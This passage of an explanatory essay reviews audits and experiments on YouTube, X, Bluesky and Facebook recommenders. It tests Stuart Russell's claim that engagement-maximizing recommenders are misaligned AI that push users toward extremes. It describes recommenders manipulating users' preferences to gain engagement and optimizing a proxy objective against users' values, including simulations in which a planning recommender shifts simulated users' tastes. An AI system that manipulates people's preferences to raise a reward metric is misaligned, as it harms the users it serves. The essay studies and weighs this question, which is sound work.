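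These are averages, and the model explained only 3 to 7 percent of the variation between videos. It could miss a minority of paths that went the other way. The far-right histories also came from just 90 people.

In a second experiment, bots replayed a far-right viewing history and then a moderate person's, to test what happens when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 videos from the far-right history. On the home page they became rarer but still appeared after 90 moderate videos, and the decline was slower after the longer far-right history. In a University of Pennsylvania article, Hosseinmardi explained that the home page depends more on a person's preferences, while the sidebar depends more on the current video. Far-right videos may therefore have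 disappeared from the sidebar partly because it never relied much on history. This helps Ledwich's case a little, since his 2019 data came from sidebars, not home pages.

### Why both results can be true

Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quoted Horta Ribeiro as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do. Haroon and colleagues' data fit this summary, even though their finding sounds like the opposite. The recommender responded strongly to political history, since a very-right first recommendation was much more likely after very-right training (65.5 percent) than after centrist training (24.1 percent). But the very-right sock puppets had watched only very-right videos, so their recommendations were still far more moderate than what they had watched.

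Haroon and colleagues mostly compared sock puppets with each other and with the start of the trail, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what the same person went on to watch. A rise from 1.2 to 2.5 percent in one small class of channels would also barely affect an average partisanship score. The results do seem to conflict on the home page, where Haroon's team found the strongest match with a viewer's politics and Hosseinmardi's found the most moderate recommendations. One possible reason is that Haroon's sock puppets had watched only political material, whereas a real person's home page also reflects interests such as music or football.

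The counterfactual bots come closer than earlier work to separating choice from recommendation, but the control bot doesn't show what a person would have watched unaided, because the real person made those choices with YouTube's recommendations on the screen. Someone might click on one of three far-right videos in a sidebar of 30, where a bot choosing at random would pick one of the three only one time in ten. The method counts the whole difference as the person's preference, even if that person would never have found the video without the sidebar. It also takes tastes as given, although earlier recommendations may have helped to form them. And for someone who watches mostly far-right videos, nearly any other selection will look moderate.

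The experiment therefore leaves the commenter's possibility open. But for desktop viewers after 2019, it rules out fairly well that the recommender typically leads its most partisan users to more extreme videos than they would choose themselves. The researchers considered it impossible to recreate the YouTube of earlier years. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and couldn't rule out that a slower experiment would give different results.

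### Real accounts and blank ones

Researchers can also get realistic watch histories by recruiting real users. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study from the fall of 2020 in which 527 people installed a browser plug-in and used their own YouTube accounts. Each began with one of 25 videos and followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the third recommendation, for 20 steps. The rule removed the participants' own choices, but the recommendations were still personalized from years of real use.

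Liberals and conservatives received slightly different recommendations, with a lot of overlap. Fourteen people, about 3 percent, ended up in what the researchers called rabbit holes, meaning a narrow range of recommendations further to the left or right than 95 percent of all recommendations in the study. Since this cut-off is relative, the 14 didn't necessarily receive extremist videos.

Unexpectedly, recommendations drifted moderately to the right for everyone, including liberals, and this drift was much larger than the difference between liberals' and conservatives' recommendations. It resembles what Haroon and colleagues found with centrist sock puppets, and seems at odds with Ledwich and Zaitsev's conclusion that the recommender gives the right no advantage. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the recommender favours right-leaning videos or YouTube simply has more of them, which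 is the same baseline problem as before, except that the baseline is the supply of videos rather than their views.

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) studied what YouTube recommends to viewers with no watch history. During the 2022 French presidential campaign, bots ran more than 12,000 sessions in YouTube's French "National News" section. Each bot picked a random video, let autoplay choose four more, and recorded the recommendations listed beside them, 1.31 million in total. YouTube's own creators and politically engaged content did better than established journalism, and newspapers and radio stations did worst. Among political figures, those on the far left and far right were disproportionately visible.

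Ledwich and Zaitsev also used visitors without a history, and found that YouTube favoured established media. The French result doesn't overturn theirs, because it comes from a different country, year and section of the site. "Far right" also means something different in the French case. Marine Le Pen, whom most observers place on the far right, reached the second round of that election, so even recommendations in proportion to popularity would have featured her camp heavily.

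Figeac and colleagues argue that their design isolates a structural bias that accumulated user preferences can't explain. The design does remove the individual visitor's preferences, but YouTube can still rank videos for a visitor with no history by how millions of other people have responded to them, so the results still reflect collective demand.

### Changing the recommendations and measuring opinions

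All of these audits measure only what YouTube shows or what people watch. The experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also measured opinions. The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real videos and real, though not personalized, YouTube recommendations, which is close to the third-party recommender Ledwich had wished for. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four studies, though exclusions reduced the first three samples from 7,851 people to 6,044.

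In those three studies, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations. For a random half of the participants, two recommendations agreed with the last video's side and two opposed it. For the other half, three agreed and one opposed it. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and answered questions about the issue a week before and again straight after.

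The slanted version raised the liberal share of videos chosen by liberals by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of those chosen by conservatives by 12. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points because the options had changed. Participants in all groups picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, so both the recommendations and their own preferences affected what they chose.

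Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. Of the many comparisons, two showed a significant effect, both in the third study, on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 1, slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so any larger effects in the other comparisons would probably have shown up. Slanted recommendations didn't reliably keep people watching either. Moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer in one study, but those who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier in another.

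The fourth study tested the rabbit hole hypothesis directly by removing viewers' choices. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The escalation had no detectable effect. Whether the sequence was liberal or conservative had some effect on moderates. The researchers had to create the escalation themselves because extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones in the recommendations they collected from YouTube.

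These results count against the idea that a slanted recommender quickly changes the politics of ordinary viewers. They are less informative about extremism, because the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, and people may hold firmer views on gun control than on a conspiracy theory they have just come across. The two versions differed by one video in four. The experiment can't show whether a shift of 0.03 after 23 minutes would fade by the next day or build up over a year. The researchers don't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

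They do cite a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, by a team that included Haroon. It used nudges to make people's news viewing more balanced, and it too changed what they watched without detectably changing their attitudes.

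## Does this evidence weaken Russell's argument that recommenders are misaligned AI?

The evidence weakens Russell's claims about politics much more than his claims about incentives. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues an objective different from what the people it affects want. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media recommenders already do this, and that nobody intended it. Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff, quoted the central passage in a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*

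Russell argues that a system designed to maximize clicks can show people what they like, but it can get more clicks by changing them so that they become more predictable. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so the software learns to push people towards extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

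| Step in the argument | What the YouTube studies say about it |
|---|---|
| The recommender maximizes clicks | Little. YouTube's engineers describe several goals, including satisfaction |
| Changing users can earn more clicks than serving their current tastes | Very little. Slanted recommendations hardly changed opinions in 23 minutes and didn't reliably keep people watching |
| Predictable users click more | Nothing |
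| People with extreme views are more predictable | Nothing |
| The recommender therefore makes people more extreme | A good deal. After 2019, bots that followed recommendations did not drift towards the extremes |
| Large political harms follow | Something. In the panel studies, very few people did most of the extremist viewing |

The evidence casts doubt on the last two steps of Russell's argument, at least for YouTube in the United States. If YouTube's recommender had learned that extremists were its most engaged users, the tests with bots should have shown some sign of it. Russell was writing about social media in general, though, and the evidence on YouTube before 2019 is thinner.

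The studies also tested for only one kind of change, a shift toward extremism. Someone who watches only chess videos is easy to predict too. A recommender that narrowed people's tastes in this way would fit the first half of Russell's argument, but a study of extremism would not detect it.

### Why looking ahead matters

Whether a recommender has an incentive to change people depends on how far ahead it optimizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate video gets an average of 0.5 clicks each time it is shown. An extreme video gets only 0.3 the first time, but it changes the viewer, so later extreme videos get 0.8 each.

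| Steps counted | Only moderate videos | Only extreme videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5 |

A recommender that optimizes for only the next click picks the moderate video, because the benefit of changing the viewer comes later. If it optimizes for clicks over two steps, the extreme video already does better, and over ten steps the difference is large.

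A short-sighted recommender can still do harm. If it happens to show this viewer one extreme video, it will then measure 0.8 clicks for extreme videos and keep showing them. It reinforces the change in the viewer even though it had no incentive to cause it.

Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change people, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would be small compared with noise and with the gain from showing them what they already like. The example gives his argument some support. If the extreme video changes only one viewer in ten, and the recommender goes back to moderate videos for the other nine, showing the extreme video still gets more clicks over ten steps, but only 5.07 compared with 5.0. A large platform has enough data to detect such a difference, but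 its software would also have to connect those later clicks with a video it showed several steps earlier.

He also distinguished changing what people want from telling them what exists. Someone who discovers a new channel may click on its later videos even if their tastes haven't changed. One commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between information and preferences was thin, and asked which of the two explains why groups disagree about abortion.

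Another commenter, reallyeli, proposed a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and they become more radical. Freitas-Groff found this more plausible than Russell's account. Both mechanisms could produce the same feed today, but they have different implications for AI safety. If Russell is right, a recommender that plans better will manipulate people better, whereas if the damage comes from chasing short-term clicks, planning further ahead might reduce it.

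An audience can also become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of an outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. This can appear as an improvement in the recommender's performance. The paper distinguishes this change in the audience's makeup from a change in a given user's interests, and Russell's argument depends on the latter.

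### Do real recommenders plan ahead?

The most concrete reply to Freitas-Groff came from a commenter, Flodorner, who pointed out that Facebook had used reinforcement learning to manage notifications. In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. Facebook had previously predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification, or to have a "meaningful interaction" because of it, and filtered notifications by a weighted score. That method missed long-term effects. The new system estimated the long-term value of sending each notification and of dropping it, then sent it if the difference was large enough. It was rewarded for activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification sent. Activity and meaningful interactions rose significantly.

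So by 2018 a large platform was using software that planned ahead to increase engagement. But it could only send or drop notifications, not choose which political posts people read, so it had few ways to make anyone more extreme. Its success also doesn't show that it changed what people wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning adds nothing over a simple predictive score when the current situation doesn't help predict the next one. But notifications have delayed effects for ordinary reasons, such as people getting tired of them. Flodorner noted that the notification paper doesn't make clear whether a system without planning could have done as well.

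YouTube is a closer case, because its engineers added Reinforce to choose videos for their long-term effect on viewing. The recommender that Ledwich and later researchers studied therefore probably did some planning, yet they found little sign that it pushed viewers towards extremes. Perhaps extreme politics didn't increase long-term viewing, or the system planned over too short a period to learn that it did. YouTube's 2019 changes may also have prevented such a push. The audits can't distinguish between these explanations.

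### The simulations Russell co-wrote

Russell later studied the problem with three other computer scientists in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which simulates users whose tastes respond to what they see. The simulation represents each taste as a direction on a circle, and all the users start near 130 degrees. At each step, the recommender offers several items and the user picks one, usually close to their taste. The user's taste then moves towards a taste they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily.

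The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. They then trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize long-run engagement. Both moved users away from their original tastes, but the second moved them much further and gathered them in one region.

To judge whether such a preference shift was harmful, the researchers rescored the chosen items both by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

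| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31 percent, which would count as a success on an engagement metric, but users ended up choosing items that their original selves would have got no value from.

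The penalty in the last row works by adding the two other scores to the objective:

objective = engagement + a × (score by starting tastes) + b × (score by tastes under random recommendations)

In the experiments, all three parts had equal weight. The penalized recommender kept users much closer to both reference points. Its engagement was about 30 percent lower than the unpenalized planner's, a drop the researchers call slight, but only about 8 percent lower than the one-step recommender's. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, which is all a real company would have.

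One weakness is that the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If a recommendation leads someone to love opera, that counts as a departure from their starting tastes. The researchers acknowledged this and presented their measures as a cautious way to flag shifts for closer inspection. Random recommendations are also only a stand-in for having no recommender, a baseline that has been hard to observe on YouTube.

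The simulation shows that Russell's conclusion can follow from his premises. It can't show that the premises are true, because the researchers built them in by making the simulated users changeable and predictable users worth more. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like this. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), in which a standard algorithm learned to shift simulated users' preferences, has the same limitation.

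Carroll and his co-authors, who included Russell, also wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Three years earlier, Russell's book had linked recommenders to the resurgence of fascism, and it is hard to see how both claims can be right.

### Engagement as a poor proxy

A weaker claim still holds even if recommenders never change what anyone wants. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. If the two differ, a recommender that maximizes engagement is misaligned, whether or not it plans ahead. The best evidence for this comes from X, formerly Twitter.

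Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 Americans in autumn 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). The participants ranked their own values using a standard psychological scale of 19 values, including tradition, caring and personal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, and the researchers checked which of these posts X was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed.

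They compared rankings using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). People's values correlated at +0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

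The researchers suspect that replies are the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. An angry reply would then bring more posts like the one that provoked it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says more broadly that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which doesn't match the data on likes and reposts.

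The evidence for this explanation is thin. The study recorded 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only 6.8 percent of these, or about 65, were replies. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Responding to the study, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies, but said that X had since changed this and greatly reduced "ragebait". Values also differ from wants, since a person who cares little about tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are saying.

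*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) asked people more directly and also found a problem. The audit compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents.

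Bluesky, a social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can test how different feeds affect users. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed that maximized engagement showed users about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. A third feed reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how people posted, liked or shared.

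Together these studies are good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy on X and Bluesky. YouTube may be different, because people don't usually reply to a video to argue with it, and the company says it also optimizes for satisfaction.

### Feeds that changed people

The most relevant experiment for Russell's stronger claim also took place on X. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made political attitudes more conservative by 0.12. For instance, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who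 stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. The share following at least one conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 percent when the algorithm was switched on. However, people had chosen their original feeds, so personality differences may also explain part of the contrast.

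A randomized experiment on X found that the recommender changed whom people chose to follow. Ledwich's side can point out that subscribers do most of the extremist viewing on YouTube, which looks like demand. But if YouTube's recommender similarly affects whom people subscribe to, some of the demand in the panel studies came from earlier recommendations.

This evidence still falls short of showing Russell's mechanism. The feed moved people to the right without making them more hostile to the other party. Nobody showed that the people who shifted became more predictable, or that their change of opinion caused the extra engagement. X's algorithm may simply have promoted posts that got many likes, and shifted people's politics as a by-product.

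Two other experiments tested the effects of removing or adding divisive posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. On a 100-point scale, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile and antidemocratic posts, and 2.5 degrees colder when they saw more. Engagement didn't change significantly in either case, and the hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones.

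*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, led from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. For up to six months, the researchers used five rankings to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. Most of the rankings were designed to promote posts that appeal across party lines or to add reliable news. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

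These experiments support Russell's premise that a feed can change people, though only a little. They give less support to the premise that making people more extreme is profitable. If people spend more time on X when its feed is less divisive, a system that maximized that time would have moved towards such a feed. The prosocial rankings also complicate the claim about proxies, because participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's summary, suggests that the rankings may have needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

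### Who can run the decisive experiment

Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) started out more worried about recommenders than Ledwich, but largely agreed with him that companies are the ones who could run the decisive experiments. In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, a report from a project of the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, they reviewed the methods available to outsiders and judged that none properly tested whether recommenders cause harm. Companies, by contrast, routinely give different versions of a recommender to different groups of users and compare the results. The report proposed that governments, starting with New Zealand's, persuade companies to use the same tests to measure whether people move towards terrorist and violent extremist content.

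Russell had a limited role in the report. The acknowledgements thank him as one of the project members who helped design the work and took part in meetings, but he isn't one of its 11 authors. A follow-up, the OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025), still held that the best methods were available only inside companies.

The experiments on X, Facebook, Reddit and Bluesky have made both Ledwich's work and the project partly out of date, since independent researchers ran them without the companies' help. But a browser extension can only reorder, remove or add posts after the platform's recommender has selected them. It can't change what the platform trained that recommender to maximize, or over what period. To test Russell's mechanism, someone would have to train one recommender to maximize the next click and another to maximize engagement over months,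 give them to similar groups of real people, and see whether the second changed its users more. YouTube could already do this. Outsiders could try it on Bluesky, with a smaller and more left-leaning group of users.
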